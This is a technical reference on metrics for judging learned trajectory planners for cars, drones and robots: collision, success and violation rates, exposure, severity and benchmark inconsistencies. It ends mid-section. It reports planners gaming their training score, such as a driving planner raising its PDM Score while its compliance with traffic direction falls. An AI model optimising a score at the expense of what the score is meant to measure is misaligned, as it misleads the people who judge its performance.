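# Safety and efficiency metrics for learned trajectory planners

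## What a test of a trajectory planner consists of

A trajectory planner is the part of an autonomous system that chooses where a vehicle or robot goes and how fast, over the next few seconds or a whole mission. In a self-driving car, it uses the output of perception software, which locates the road and other road users, and sends the chosen trajectory to a controller, which turns it into steering and braking. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, compared car planners that output six future positions, half a second apart, which the car begins to follow before the planner computes the next six. A drone planner's output can be simpler. Gong and Chang (2025), in *Safe and Economical UAV Trajectory Planning in Low-Altitude Airspace*, simulated a drone that collects data from 11 to 15 ground devices in a 500-metre square of city, and their planner picks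 one horizontal velocity per time slot. It must steer the drone around tall buildings, no-fly zones and other drones, slow it down over housing, and land it in the far corner before its energy runs out.

Engineers write a rule-based planner by hand. The one in Gong and Chang's comparison flies the drone to the nearest device that still has data, goes around buildings and no-fly zones, hovers or backs off when another drone is in the way, slows down over housing, and heads for the landing area once the remaining energy is only just enough to get there.

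A learned planner gets its behaviour from training. In imitation learning, as *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) describes it, developers record expert drivers and train a model to reproduce what the expert did in each situation. According to *DriveMLP* (2026), this is the dominant method for cars because it scales well to large collections of human driving. Its known weakness is that errors compound. Small mistakes take the car further and further from the expert's path, and it soon meets situations that the recordings do not contain. In reinforcement learning, the planner acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each step. Training then makes it more likely to choose the actions that earned higher rewards.

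Many recent planners are hybrids, for example a neural network that proposes a trajectory and hand-written code that corrects it. Hybrid, rule-based and purely learned planners get similar scores. On one standard set of scenarios from nuPlan, a benchmark of recorded city driving, Look lists a hybrid at 94.3 points, a rule-based planner at 92.8 and a purely learned one at 89.9. These gaps are small enough that the benchmark's scoring method can determine which planner ranks first.

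### From a scenario to a rate

A test starts from scenarios, which fix the map, the starting position, the goal and the other traffic. Gong and Chang randomly chose the number of no-fly zones and building blocks in their city. The nuPlan scenarios come from 1,282 hours of manual driving that Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) recorded in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Their paper, *Towards learning-based planning*, defines 73 types of scenario to look for in the recordings.

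A run is one test from start to end; papers also call it an episode, mission, route, scene or rollout. The ego vehicle is the vehicle or robot that the tested planner controls. Each benchmark has its own conditions for ending a run. In HUGSIM, a photorealistic driving simulator that Look used, a run ends at the first collision, when the car leaves or completes the route, or after about 100 seconds. *AerialDojo-200K* (2026), a benchmark for drones that search for objects, ends a run when the drone chooses to stop, collides or uses up its allowed actions. Its operators log runs that fail because of infrastructure and rerun them separately. Ending conditions affect collision counts, because a run that ends at the first collision cannot include a second.

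In an open-loop test, the planner proposes a trajectory at each moment of a recorded drive, but the vehicle still moves as recorded. The score depends on how closely the proposal matches what the human driver did, or on whether it would have hit anything. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle carries out the plan, so braking late at one moment changes the situation the planner faces at the next. Closed-loop metrics can therefore assess the resulting driving, including severe failures, efficiency and comfort, as *Sequence of Expert* (2025) explains for nuPlan.

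During the run, the simulator logs the position, heading and speed of the ego vehicle and of everything that moves around it at each time step. In closed loop, the logged ego motion is the motion the controller produced, which can differ considerably from the motion the planner planned. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examined one learned driving planner whose plans reached an average peak acceleration of 2.84 m/s², while the car's executed peak along its direction of travel averaged 1.20 m/s². A comfort metric computed from the log would rate the gentler, executed motion.

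A program then searches the log for events. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) counts collisions at three levels for indoor robots that follow written instructions. A time step is a collision step if an obstacle cuts short the forward movement the robot had commanded. An unbroken string of collision steps is one collision event, and a run with at least one collision step is a run with contact. For example, if a robot scrapes a wall from step 40 to step 44 and bumps a chair at step 90, the log holds six collision steps and two collision events, and the run counts once as a run with contact.

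The last step is an average over runs. If $c_i$ is 1 when run $i$ contains a collision and 0 when it does not, then over $N$ runs

$$\text{collision rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i .$$

Gong and Chang use this definition, which records only whether a run had a collision. A run with one scrape, a run with one full-speed crash and a run with twenty separate collisions all count as 1. *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (2026), a benchmark for drones steered by language models, instead defines collision rate as the share of steps with a collision. The 200-step run above would contribute 3% under that definition and 100% under Gong and Chang's.

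### Ten drone missions

Suppose a developer sends a data-collecting drone on ten simulated missions, with these results.

| Mission | Course of the mission | Arrived | Collision | Speed limit broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Flies to the landing area without incident | yes | no | no |
| 7 | Clips a building, flies on and lands | yes | yes | no |
| 8 | Speeds over housing and lands | yes | no | yes |
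| 9 | Hits another drone and crashes | no | yes | no |
| 10 | Is still in the air when time runs out | no | no | no |

Missions 7 and 9 contain a collision, so the collision rate is 2/10. Only mission 8 breaks a limit that comes from law or regulation, so the rule violation rate is 1/10. The success rate for the same ten missions depends on how the developer defines success. If the drone only has to arrive, the rate is 8/10. If it must arrive without a collision, mission 7 no longer counts and the rate is 7/10. If it must arrive without any violation, mission 8 no longer counts either and the rate is 6/10.

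Published drone benchmarks differ in whether a collision makes a flight a failure. *KinoUAV* (2026) counts a flight as a success if the drone finishes within 6 metres of the target, even if it collided on the way, and reports the collision rate separately. *AerialDojo-200K* requires the drone to stop within 3 metres of the target, within the action limit and without a collision. Ignoring the difference in distance, the ten missions would score 8/10 by the *KinoUAV* rule and 7/10 by the *AerialDojo-200K* rule.

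A success rate of 80% does not imply a collision rate of 20%. In the example, the two rates add up to one if success means arrival, but only because mission 7 counts in both rates and mission 10 in neither, so they cancel out. With the stricter definitions, the sums are 9/10 and 8/10. The overlap can be much larger than one successful mission in eight. Pham and colleagues ran six published navigation systems in the usual simulator setting, which lets a robot slide along whatever it touches, and found contact in 38.5% to 56.8% of the successful runs, depending on the system.

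Some papers report outcome rates that add up to 100%. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested robots that had 50 seconds to cross a crowd of 20 simulated pedestrians. Their best planner succeeded in 96.93% of runs, collided in 2.93% and timed out in 0.13%. Apart from rounding, these rates add up because timeouts have their own column and each run is counted under only one outcome.

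### Metrics and rewards

A metric serves to judge a planner. A reward serves to train one, as does a loss, its counterpart in imitation learning, which is typically the gap between the model's output and the expert's. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out how they relate. Write $\pi$ for a planner, $\tau$ for one run and $R$ for the reward at a single step, which depends on the situation $s_t$, the action $a_t$ and the situation that follows. Then

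$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),\qquad J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[G(\tau)\right].$$

The return $G$ is the total for one run, and $J$ is its expected value over the runs the planner would produce. Reinforcement learning searches for a planner with a high $J$. An evaluation has the same form but uses a different $G$. If $G$ is 1 for a run with a collision and 0 otherwise, the 2/10 from the ten missions is an estimate of $J$, and lower values are better. Knox and colleagues point out that different definitions of $J$ typically rank planners differently. This holds whether $J$ is used in training or reported in a results table.

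Rewards and metrics often share terms because both are attempts to write down what people want from the trip: arrive, hit nothing, obey the rules, waste no energy. They rarely match exactly, because a yes-or-no flag makes a poor teacher. Most steps of most runs contain no collision, so a planner that learned from the flag alone would get almost no guidance on how to avoid one. Gong and Chang therefore penalise closeness. Their drone loses nothing while the nearest other drone is at least 15 metres away and the full 0.4 points per step at 5 metres or less; at a distance $d$ in between it loses

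$$0.4\times\frac{15-d}{15-5}.$$

At 10 metres, the penalty for closeness is 0.2 points a step, although the collision rate is unaffected. The penalty for speeding over housing also depends on the degree. The limit is 5 m/s and the drone can fly at 10 m/s, so the penalty is 0.12 points for a step at 6 m/s and 0.6 for a step at top speed, but a mission with either counts as one violation in the rule violation rate. The reward for collecting data is 8 points a step, which offsets twenty steps at the full penalty for closeness, so a planner can raise its return during training by taking risks that would later show up in a collision rate.

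Yao and colleagues also had difficulty with sparse feedback. Their reward includes +10 for reaching the goal and −20 for hitting a pedestrian, but during training they limit how far the robot intrudes into the space around pedestrians and their predicted positions. They chose this over limiting the collision rate because intrusions give the robot feedback much more often.

Knox and colleagues are wary of such hints. Of the 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving that they reviewed, 13 rewarded behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, rather than the outcome itself. A planner can collect these rewards while driving worse. They advise keeping the hints separate from the true reward and, where possible, making the true reward equivalent to the main metric used to judge the planner. Some researchers also report the return as a result,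 as *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (2026) does alongside success and collision rates. The return can be used to compare planners under one reward function, but not across papers that weight the reward terms differently.

A planner trained with a benchmark's score as its reward can improve on that score while getting worse at something the score doesn't count. Zhu and colleagues compared versions of the same driving planners before and after reinforcement learning. For a planner called ReCogDrive, the reward was the PDM Score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines collisions, road departures, progress and comfort. The score of the smaller of its two versions rose from 0.863 to 0.905, but its compliance with the direction of traffic, which has zero weight in the PDM Score, fell from 0.980 to 0.967. This decline is not inevitable, since another planner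 in the comparison, NoRD, improved on both measures with the same kind of reward. But a good score is weaker evidence of good driving when the planner was trained on that score, and results tables seldom show which planners were.

### When a lower rate means a safer planner

For every metric in this reference, the question is when a lower reported rate means a safer planner. The answer sometimes depends on how the program detects a collision. Look compared a rule-based planner with the learned planner of UniAD, a well-known driving model, on the same recorded scenes in open loop. A test that checks the car's true outline at every time step gave a collision rate of 0.14% for the rule-based planner and 0.53% for UniAD's. A coarser test, which uses a box that ignores which way the car is pointing, reversed the order, with 0.75% for the rule-based planner and 0.28% for UniAD's. Most of the rule-based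 planner's collisions under the coarser test came from two scenes in which the car was standing still and the test had put the box in the wrong place. That is a good reason to trust the first test over the second, but a reader couldn't tell this from the rates alone.

Choosing the denominator for a collision rate is harder when both options are sound, because they can rank planners differently. Yao and colleagues also tested two classic rule-based methods in their crowd, social force and ORCA. Social force had a collision in 21.44% of runs, timed out in 62.96% and reached the goal in only 15.60%. ORCA had a collision in 27.52% and reached the goal in 67.84%. Which planner looks safer depends on exposure, the amount of activity in the denominator. Social force has fewer runs with a collision per 100 metres travelled, about 0.6 against 1.4 going by the average path lengths in the same table,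 but more than three times as many per run that reaches the goal, about 1.4 against 0.4.

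## Collision rate and what it counts

To detect collisions, a program checks at each time step whether the ego vehicle touches any nearby object. The result depends on the shapes used to represent the vehicle and the objects, and on the length of the time step.

### Shape and distance

The simplest shape is a point. In *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026), a planned path collides if any point on it comes within a distance of 0.6 of the path another road user took. That one distance has to stand in for the size of both bodies. Discs make the sizes explicit. Hajizadeh, Pourrafi Arabani and colleagues (2026), in *OASIS*, simulated a mobile robot among fixed and moving obstacles and computed its clearance from obstacle $i$ as

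$$c_i=\lVert p-o_i\rVert-r-\rho_i ,$$

where $p$ and $o_i$ are the two centres, $r$ is the robot's radius of 0.25 metres and $\rho_i$ is the obstacle's radius. The robot has collided when $c_i\le 0$.

Discs suit a round robot better than a car. A car 4.8 metres long and 1.9 metres wide needs a disc with a radius of 2.6 metres to cover its corners. Two such discs overlap when their centres are less than 5.2 metres apart, which happens every time one car passes another in the next lane. Driving benchmarks therefore mostly use rectangles.

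The distance in a point test is often a convention that comes with the dataset. In *Non-differentiable Reward Optimization for Diffusion-based Autonomous Motion Planning*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) tested a planner that produces a trajectory by gradually removing noise from a random one. They used two sets of pedestrian paths and, following earlier papers, counted a collision at 0.6 metres on CrowdNav and at 0.2 metres on ETH-UCY. Two adults whose centres are 0.2 metres apart already overlap, so the ETH-UCY test misses contacts that the CrowdNav test would catch. Even so, the planner's collision rate was higher on ETH-UCY, at 8.79% against 1.50% on CrowdNav. The ETH-UCY paths were also longer, at 4.8 seconds against 3.2, and the crowds were different, so readers cannot tell from the two rates how much the collision distance, path length and crowds each contributed.

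A robot arm's collision rate depends on which parts of the arm the program checks. Eiyike, Ataei and colleagues (2026), in *SE(3) Neural Potential Fields for 6-DoF Trajectory Planning Directly from Images*, trained a planner to bring an arm's gripper to an object on a cluttered table. One of their measures is the share of executed paths on which the gripper's centre point never enters an obstacle. The other is the share of arm positions in which any link touches an obstacle, which they computed by replaying the joint angles and modelling each link as a capsule.

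| Planner, scene with eight objects | Gripper paths without collision | Arm positions with a link in collision |
|---|---|---|
| RRT* on a reconstructed model of the scene | 100% | 20.6% |
| Learned planner, earlier version | 25% | 20.6% |
| Learned planner, new version | 100% | 5.5% |

RRT* is as safe as the new learned planner and far safer than the earlier one if only the gripper is checked for collisions, but no safer than the earlier one if the whole arm is checked. The point test is lenient even for the gripper. When Eiyike and colleagues ran the planners without executing the paths, RRT* passed the obstacles in this scene at an average minimum distance of 1.8 centimetres, and every path counted as collision-free. Elsewhere in the same paper, they count anything closer than 4.5 centimetres, the gripper's radius, as a collision, a standard that most of the RRT* paths would fail.

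Some published collision rates are judged from images, without a contact test. *ReactDrive* (2026), a model that generates future camera images for driving, uses a program to find vehicles in those images and flag a frame if a vehicle's box overlaps the region just ahead of the ego vehicle. In *MUSON* (2025), a dataset for robots that move among pedestrians, people judge from a picture whether the chosen action would make the robot hit something. Neither rate is comparable with one based on the geometry of the scene.

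### Contacts between samples

A program that compares only the logged positions misses any contact that begins and ends between two of them. Suppose two drones fly straight at each other at 10 m/s, the top speed of the drone in Gong and Chang's simulation. They close at 20 m/s, so if the program checks every 0.5 seconds, they move 10 metres relative to each other between checks. If a collision is defined as their centres being within 1 metre of each other, they are in contact for only 2 of those 10 metres, and a check detects the collision one time in five. The other four times, in a simulator without contact physics, the drones pass through each other and the run counts as safe.

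For a head-on collision with collision distance $D$, closing speed $v$ and time $\Delta t$ between checks, the chance of catching it is

$$P=\min\left(1,\ \frac{2D}{v\,\Delta t}\right).$$

A smaller collision distance needs more frequent checks. The pedestrian data that Lee and colleagues used have one position every 0.4 seconds. In that time, two people walking towards each other at 1.3 m/s each get 1.04 metres closer. A check always catches a head-on collision with the CrowdNav distance of 0.6 metres, but only 38% of the time with the ETH-UCY distance of 0.2 metres. Hajizadeh and colleagues also checked only at sampled steps, but theirs were 0.1 seconds apart. Their robot moved at most 1.05 m/s, or about 10 centimetres between checks, so the program could miss only a glancing touch against a fixed obstacle.

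One remedy is to fill in the missing positions. The NAVSIM benchmark uses recordings with two frames a second, and Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, describe how it interpolates the boxes around other road users to ten a second. Another is to compute the closest approach between two checks. If $r$ is the relative position at the first check and $w$ the relative velocity, which the program assumes to be constant until the next check, then

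$$t^*=-\frac{r\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2},\qquad d_{\min}=\lVert r+t^*w\rVert ,$$

with $t^*$ limited to the interval between the checks. Suppose the two drones are 4 metres apart at one check and 6 metres apart on the far side of each other at the next. Both distances are well above 1 metre, but the formula gives $t^*=4/20=0.2$ seconds and a minimum distance of zero.

### Events that papers merge

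Papers also differ in which events they count as collisions. In *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation*, where a drone flies through a simulated forest, the collision rate is the share of runs that end early because the drone hit an obstacle, hit the ground or crossed the edge of the test area. The reward function distinguishes between these events, giving −50 points for hitting an obstacle and −20 for leaving the permitted space. Hajizadeh and colleagues also count boundary violations as collisions, so the 19.2% collision rate they report for their best planner includes them. They count a breach of the safety margin separately, defining it as clearance below 6 centimetres, with or without contact.

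Other drone papers count only physical contact as a collision. *HUGE-Bench* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests drones in digital copies of real sites and checks for contact with a 3D surface mesh. Crossing a boundary or entering a no-fly zone would not register, because neither has a surface. Among the ten drone missions described earlier, mission 10 ended when time ran out. If the drone had instead crossed the edge of the test area, the collision rate would be 3/10 under the forest paper's definition and 2/10 under one that requires contact.

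Counting road departures as collisions can hide a difference in collision rate between planners. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues trained driving planners by self-play, in which a copy of the planner controls every vehicle in the simulation. They tested the planners on 10,000 recorded scenes in which the other road users followed their recorded paths. The planner trained by self-play alone collided in 2.7% of scenes and left the road in 0.6%. A version also trained to stay close to the behavior in 30 minutes of human driving collided in 2.0% and left the road in 1.4%. If leaving the road counted as a collision and no scene contained both, the rates would be 3.3% and 3.4%.

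### Fault

Recorded traffic cannot react to the ego vehicle, the car the tested planner controls. If the ego vehicle waits where the human driver went ahead, a recorded car may drive into it from behind. The nuPlan benchmark therefore penalises only at-fault collisions. *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues) defines a collision as at fault if the ego vehicle hits something stationary, if its front hits a moving road user, or if its side makes contact while it is in an intersection or in more than one lane. The rule excludes hits from behind, and side contacts while the ego vehicle keeps to its own lane outside an intersection.

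NAVSIM uses the same three cases and turns them into a score for each scene:

$$\text{score}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{no at-fault collision}\\ 0.5 & \text{one at-fault collision with a static object}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The benchmark multiplies the rest of the scene's score by this number, so hitting one traffic cone halves an otherwise perfect result. "Static" refers to the object's class, such as cones, not to whether it is moving. Hitting a parked car always counts as an at-fault collision because the car is stationary, but the score is 0 because it is classed as a vehicle. nuPlan also gives half the score for hitting a static object.

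The case for leaving out the other collisions is that a planner could avoid many of them only by driving exactly as the recorded driver did. Cornelisse and colleagues describe some collisions with replayed traffic as effectively unavoidable for this reason. Counting them would penalise a planner for being more cautious than the recorded driver.

The at-fault rule does not count collisions in which the planner is hit from behind, even though the planner can cause them. A car that brakes hard on a clear road creates a danger even if an attentive driver behind could have stopped, but the rule treats it like a car that was standing at a red light. The rule can also count collisions against a planner that did not cause them. Dauner and colleagues point out that nuPlan's recordings contain only what the original car could see. When the tested car is somewhere else, another vehicle can appear right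 in front of it, and the resulting collision counts as the tested car's fault. Even the replayed human drives score only 99 out of 100 on nuPlan's measure of at-fault collisions, and the best planner in their paper scores 98. A one-point difference may be due as much to the recordings as to the driving.

The choice can reverse a ranking. Cornelisse and colleagues also tested SMART, a model trained by imitation on 52 days of human driving.

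| Planner | All collisions | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| SMART, 52 days of human driving | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| Self-play, no human driving | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human driving | 2.0% | 0.7% |

SMART has more collisions than plain self-play but fewer at-fault ones. Its average progress along the route was 88.5%, against 100% for self-play. It may have driven more slowly than the recorded driver, causing the replayed cars behind to run into it. In real traffic, most of those drivers would have braked, but a car that keeps getting in the way of others can still cause harm. The two columns are more informative together than either is alone. The planner in the last row is better than the other two in both.

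### Exposure

The choice of exposure measure can change which planner looks safer, as it did for the two rule-based methods in the simulated crowd. Suppose planner A has 4 collisions in 100 runs covering 400 km, and planner B has 3 in 100 runs covering 150 km. Each planner's runs took 10 hours in total, and A met other vehicles at crossings 500 times and B 250 times.

| Exposure | Planner A | Planner B | Lower rate |
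|---|---|---|---|
| Per 100 runs | 4 | 3 | B |
| Per 100 km | 1.0 | 2.0 | A |
| Per 10 hours | 4 | 3 | B |
| Per 100 encounters | 0.8 | 1.2 | A |

B had fewer collisions per run than A but more per kilometre. Its runs were shorter, averaging 1.5 km against A's 4 km, so each run gave it less opportunity to hit anything. Over 400 km, the expected number of collisions is 4 with A and 8 with B. The rate per run would be the better guide only if B's short runs were all that the job required.

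Measuring collisions per hour can produce a similar reversal. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) compares programs that search for traffic situations in which a driving system crashes, so a higher rate is better. The paper's own method produced a collision in 90.79% of its scenarios, compared with 79.09% for a rival called PAFOT, but PAFOT found more collisions per hour of simulated driving on average. According to the paper, this may be because PAFOT sometimes places another vehicle right beside the tested car, which causes a burst of collisions in very little time.

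Collision rates per run favour planners that do little. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* that a static planner brought the collision rate to zero in a Waymo simulation challenge without being safe. In *HUGE-Bench*, Guo and colleagues report that OpenVLA had the lowest collision rate of the models, 0.3%, against 1.1% for π0. But OpenVLA barely carried out its instructions, and they mention spinning in place as an example of such behaviour. They also report a score from 0 to 1 that gives credit only for reaching the goal without a collision, and more credit for a shorter path. OpenVLA scored 0.03 and π0 scored 0.80. Rates per hour have a similar weakness, because a planner that waits accumulates hours with little risk of collision.

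Dividing collisions by distance corrects for inactivity, but some kilometres are much harder to drive than others. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) tests a single planner in two towns of the CARLA driving simulator. The planner hit other vehicles 1.63 times per kilometre on the validation routes in one town, notably more often than on the training routes in the other. Rates per kilometre are therefore comparable only on the same routes, or at least on routes with similar traffic.

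Counting encounters reflects the opportunities for a collision more closely, but it requires a definition of an encounter. Lee and colleagues define their collision rate over pairs of agents, and each CrowdNav scene contains the robot and five people. If 1.5% of the pairs collide, the share of scenes with a collision lies between 1.5%, if every such scene has five collisions, and 7.5%, if none has more than one. Reading the figure as a rate per scene could therefore underestimate that rate by up to a factor of five.

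The collision rate also depends on how we combine runs. Suppose one run covers 10 km without a collision and another ends in a collision after 0.1 km. Dividing total collisions by total distance gives about 0.1 collisions per kilometre. Computing a rate for each run and averaging the two gives 5 per kilometre. The first method is usually better because the second gives a 0.1 km run as much weight as a 10 km run.

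### Severity and near misses

The most direct way to tell a scrape from a fatal crash is the speed of the impact. *CCFM* (2026), a method for generating dangerous traffic scenes, uses the relative speed of the two vehicles at the moment of contact, averaged over the $M_{\text{col}}$ scenes that contain a collision:

$$\text{severity}=\frac{1}{M_{\text{col}}}\sum_{n=1}^{M_{\text{col}}}\left\lVert v_{\text{ego}}^{\,n}-v_{\text{other}}^{\,n}\right\rVert .$$

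Average impact speed per collision can be a misleading measure of a planner's safety. Suppose planner C has ten scrapes at 1 m/s and one impact at 15 m/s in 100 runs, for an average of 2.3 m/s. Planner D has the same serious impact but no scrapes, so its average is 15 m/s. D is clearly safer, but its average is more than six times as high. Counting the collisions above a stated speed avoids this problem. With a threshold of 5 m/s, each planner has one collision per 100 runs.

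That count requires a threshold, and no single speed suits every kind of collision. An impact at 5 m/s that dents a bumper can seriously injure a pedestrian. Between vehicles, mass matters too. If a vehicle of mass $m_1$ hits one of mass $m_2$ at relative speed $v$ and they stay together after the impact, the first vehicle's velocity changes by

$$\Delta v_1=\frac{m_2}{m_1+m_2}\,v .$$

When a 1.5-tonne car and a 15-tonne truck collide at a relative speed of 11 m/s, the car's velocity changes by 10 m/s and the truck's by 1 m/s. The relative speed is the same for both, but the people in the car are in far more danger.

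Impact speed adds nothing about the runs without a collision, which are nearly all of them. For these, the usual supplement is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present speed and direction. For a car that follows another in the same lane,

$$\text{time to collision}=\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{closing speed}},$$

so a gap of 20 metres that shrinks at 10 m/s gives 2 seconds. The measure has a blind spot. A car 2 metres behind another on a motorway, at exactly the same speed, has an infinite time to collision, although it would hit the car in front if that car braked.

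A scene passes in nuPlan if the time to collision always stays above 0.95 seconds, and in NAVSIM if it always stays above 0.9 seconds. In practice, both benchmarks fail a scene if the projected boxes of the vehicles overlap at any step up to 0.9 seconds ahead, because nuPlan projects in steps of 0.1 seconds and NAVSIM in steps of 0.3 seconds. The step size matters more than the difference in limits, because NAVSIM's coarser steps can miss a brief overlap, for instance with a cyclist crossing the car's path. In the nuPlan scenes that Dauner and colleagues used, the replayed human drives scored 94 out of 100 on this test and their best planner scored 93. About 6% of ordinary human drives would thus count as near misses, which suggests that the limit also catches some normal driving in dense traffic.

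Luo and colleagues object to fixed limits because the time a driver needs depends on the situation. They start from a formula for the time required,

$$\tau=t_{\text{react}}+\frac{v_{\text{close}}}{a_{\text{avail}}}+\epsilon ,$$

where $t_{\text{react}}$ is the reaction time, $v_{\text{close}}$ the closing speed, $a_{\text{avail}}$ the available braking and $\epsilon$ a small allowance for uncertainty. With a reaction time of 1 second, braking at 5 m/s² and no allowance, a closing speed of 5 m/s requires 2 seconds and one of 20 m/s requires 5. A learned model then adjusts the typical requirement to the situation, by at most a factor of two in either direction, and combines it with a prediction of when a critical event will occur. The result is a risk between 0 and 1 for each nearby road user.

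A continuous risk score separates a trajectory with a wide margin from one that avoided contact by a fraction of a second, which a collision flag cannot do. But the model learns from critical events, which include braking or swerving harder than in 95% of comparable moments in the same dataset, so the standard for a critical event varies between datasets. The total risk also rises with the number of road users. Ten road users with a risk of 0.05 each give a total of $1-0.95^{10}=0.40$, so Luo and colleagues compare trajectories only in scenes with the same road users around the car. The score is most useful when reported with a collision rate on identical scenes.

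### The nuScenes collision rates

Several of these problems occurred together in open-loop tests on nuScenes, a dataset of city drives recorded in clips of about 20 seconds. The tested plans had six positions over 3 seconds. The original papers reported average collision rates of 0.21% for the learned planner VAD and 0.31% for UniAD, so VAD looked safer. *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) showed that the two papers had computed different quantities.

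The largest difference between UniAD's and VAD's collision rates is how they treat time. UniAD's rate at 3 seconds is the share of plans in collision at exactly that moment. VAD's is an average over all six steps up to 3 seconds, including the early steps, when collisions are rare. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024) criticises this averaging in its supplement for treating the steps of one plan as independent events, and replaces the average with a flag that is 1 if any step up to that time is in collision. If a plan passes through another car at 1.5 seconds and touches nothing else, it counts at 3 seconds as 0 by UniAD's method, 1/6 by VAD's and 1 by the supplement's. Only the last corresponds to what would happen on the road, where the car could not pass through the other one and continue.

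The programs also differed in what they left out. UniAD's program excluded pedestrians. VAD's dropped a clip if any of its frames was invalid, whereas UniAD's kept the clip and gave the invalid frames an error of zero. Weng and colleagues converted VAD's method into UniAD's step by step, using the same planner trajectories throughout. Removing the averaging over time raised VAD's collision rate from 0.21% to 0.51%. UniAD's treatment of invalid frames then lowered it to 0.44%, and excluding pedestrians lowered it further to 0.38%.

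Both programs had two further faults. Like the coarser of Look's two tests, they used a box that ignores the car's heading. According to the supplement, this produced false collisions in curves and hid real ones. They also drew the scene on a grid of half-metre cells, in which a car waiting close behind another could appear to touch it. As a result, UniAD's method counted collisions in 0.36% of cases for paths that human drivers had driven safely, and VAD's did so in 0.96%. The programs excluded those frames when scoring planners, so they probably also removed some of the scenes with the closest traffic. After Weng and colleagues turned the box with the car and used a finer grid, the human paths had no collisions.

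The new protocol also includes pedestrians. The table gives the average of the collision rates at 1, 2 and 3 seconds, with PARA-Drive, the planner the same researchers introduced.

| Method of computing the rate | VAD | UniAD | PARA-Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each planner's original paper | 0.21% | 0.31% | – |
| VAD's method for all | 0.22% | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| UniAD's method for all | 0.38% | 0.31% | 0.30% |
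| New protocol, all scenes | 0.37% | 0.45% | 0.26% |
| New protocol, turns and lane changes only | 0.39% | 0.24% | 0.24% |

VAD has a lower collision rate than UniAD in the original papers, but a higher one when both are scored with the same old method, whichever of the two is used. Under the new protocol, VAD's rate is lower than UniAD's overall but higher when only turns and lane changes count. PARA-Drive has the highest rate of the three by VAD's method and the lowest, or a tie for the lowest, in the rows below it. PARA-Drive's developers also wrote the new protocol, but this is not a reason for caution because the human paths independently showed that the old methods were faulty.

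The differences are also small in absolute terms. The set of turns and lane changes has 686 frames, so UniAD's rate of 0.73% at 3 seconds is 5 colliding plans and VAD's 0.87% is 6. At 2 seconds, UniAD has 0 and VAD has 2. The last reversal in the table therefore depends on three collisions. When Dauner and colleagues introduced NAVSIM, they cited the nuScenes inconsistencies as a reason to score all planners with one program on an independent server.

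## Constraint and rule violation rates

A planner can avoid every collision and still speed, drive in the oncoming lane or move a robot's joint past its safe range. Constraint violation rates measure how often a planner breaks such limits. Developers have more choices in how to calculate these rates than collision rates, because limits written for people rarely specify how to test for a violation.

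### From a written limit to a test

To test whether a car keeps to its lane, a developer has to choose a quantity to measure, the places where the rule applies, a tolerance and the unit to count. The driving benchmark NAVSIM v2 measures the car's distance from the centreline of its route. According to *CodeWAM* (2026), a car fails if it stays more than 0.5 metres from the centreline for 2 seconds, excluding time in intersections. The unit is a 4-second scene. A car that drives 0.6 metres off-centre for 2 seconds therefore fails, but one that swings out by 3 metres and returns after 1.9 seconds passes.

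Sharp thresholds can give nearly identical trajectories very different scores. *CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for these thresholds when generating examples to train a driving planner. It compared neighbouring trajectories that differed in how far the car moved sideways. Wherever the PDM Score dropped by more than 0.25 from one trajectory to the next, it added an example between them so that the planner could learn where the boundary was.

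A violation rate is only informative if the planner could plausibly have broken the limit. In *DRIVE*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) compared four planners under an acceleration limit of 5 m/s², using drone-recorded traffic at urban intersections. All four had a violation rate of 0.00% for this limit, but they could only choose accelerations between −2 and 2 m/s² along each axis, so they could hardly have broken it.

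A planner can score well for obeying traffic lights even if it ignores them, because many scenes have no red light. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) introduced NAVSIM v2 in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* and tested 11 planners on 450 difficult recorded scenes. One planner, which keeps the car's current speed and direction, scored 99.3% for obeying traffic lights. A learned planner called GuideFlow had the same score, although it stayed on the road in 98.0% of scenes and the simpler planner did so in only 42.8%. If 10 of the 450 scenes had a red light within reach, a planner that ignored every red light would score 97.8% over all the scenes but 0% over those 10.

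Lane-keeping scores also depend on where the car starts. In the second stage of NAVSIM v2, the car starts up to 2 metres to either side of where the human driver was. DrivoR, the best learned planner in the comparison, had a lane-keeping score of 94.8% from the original positions and 56.0% in the second stage. The artificial camera images in the second stage may explain part of the drop, but a car that starts 2 metres off-centre also has 2 seconds to get back within half a metre of the centre.

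### Runs, time steps and severity

Write $v_{i,t}=1$ if run $i$ breaks the limit at time step $t$ and 0 if it does not, and $e_{i,t}$ for the amount by which it exceeds the limit. With $N$ runs of $T_i$ steps each, the two most common rates are

$$\text{per-run rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\max_t v_{i,t},\qquad \text{per-step rate}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_t v_{i,t}}{\sum_i T_i}.$$

Two other measures take account of severity or duration:

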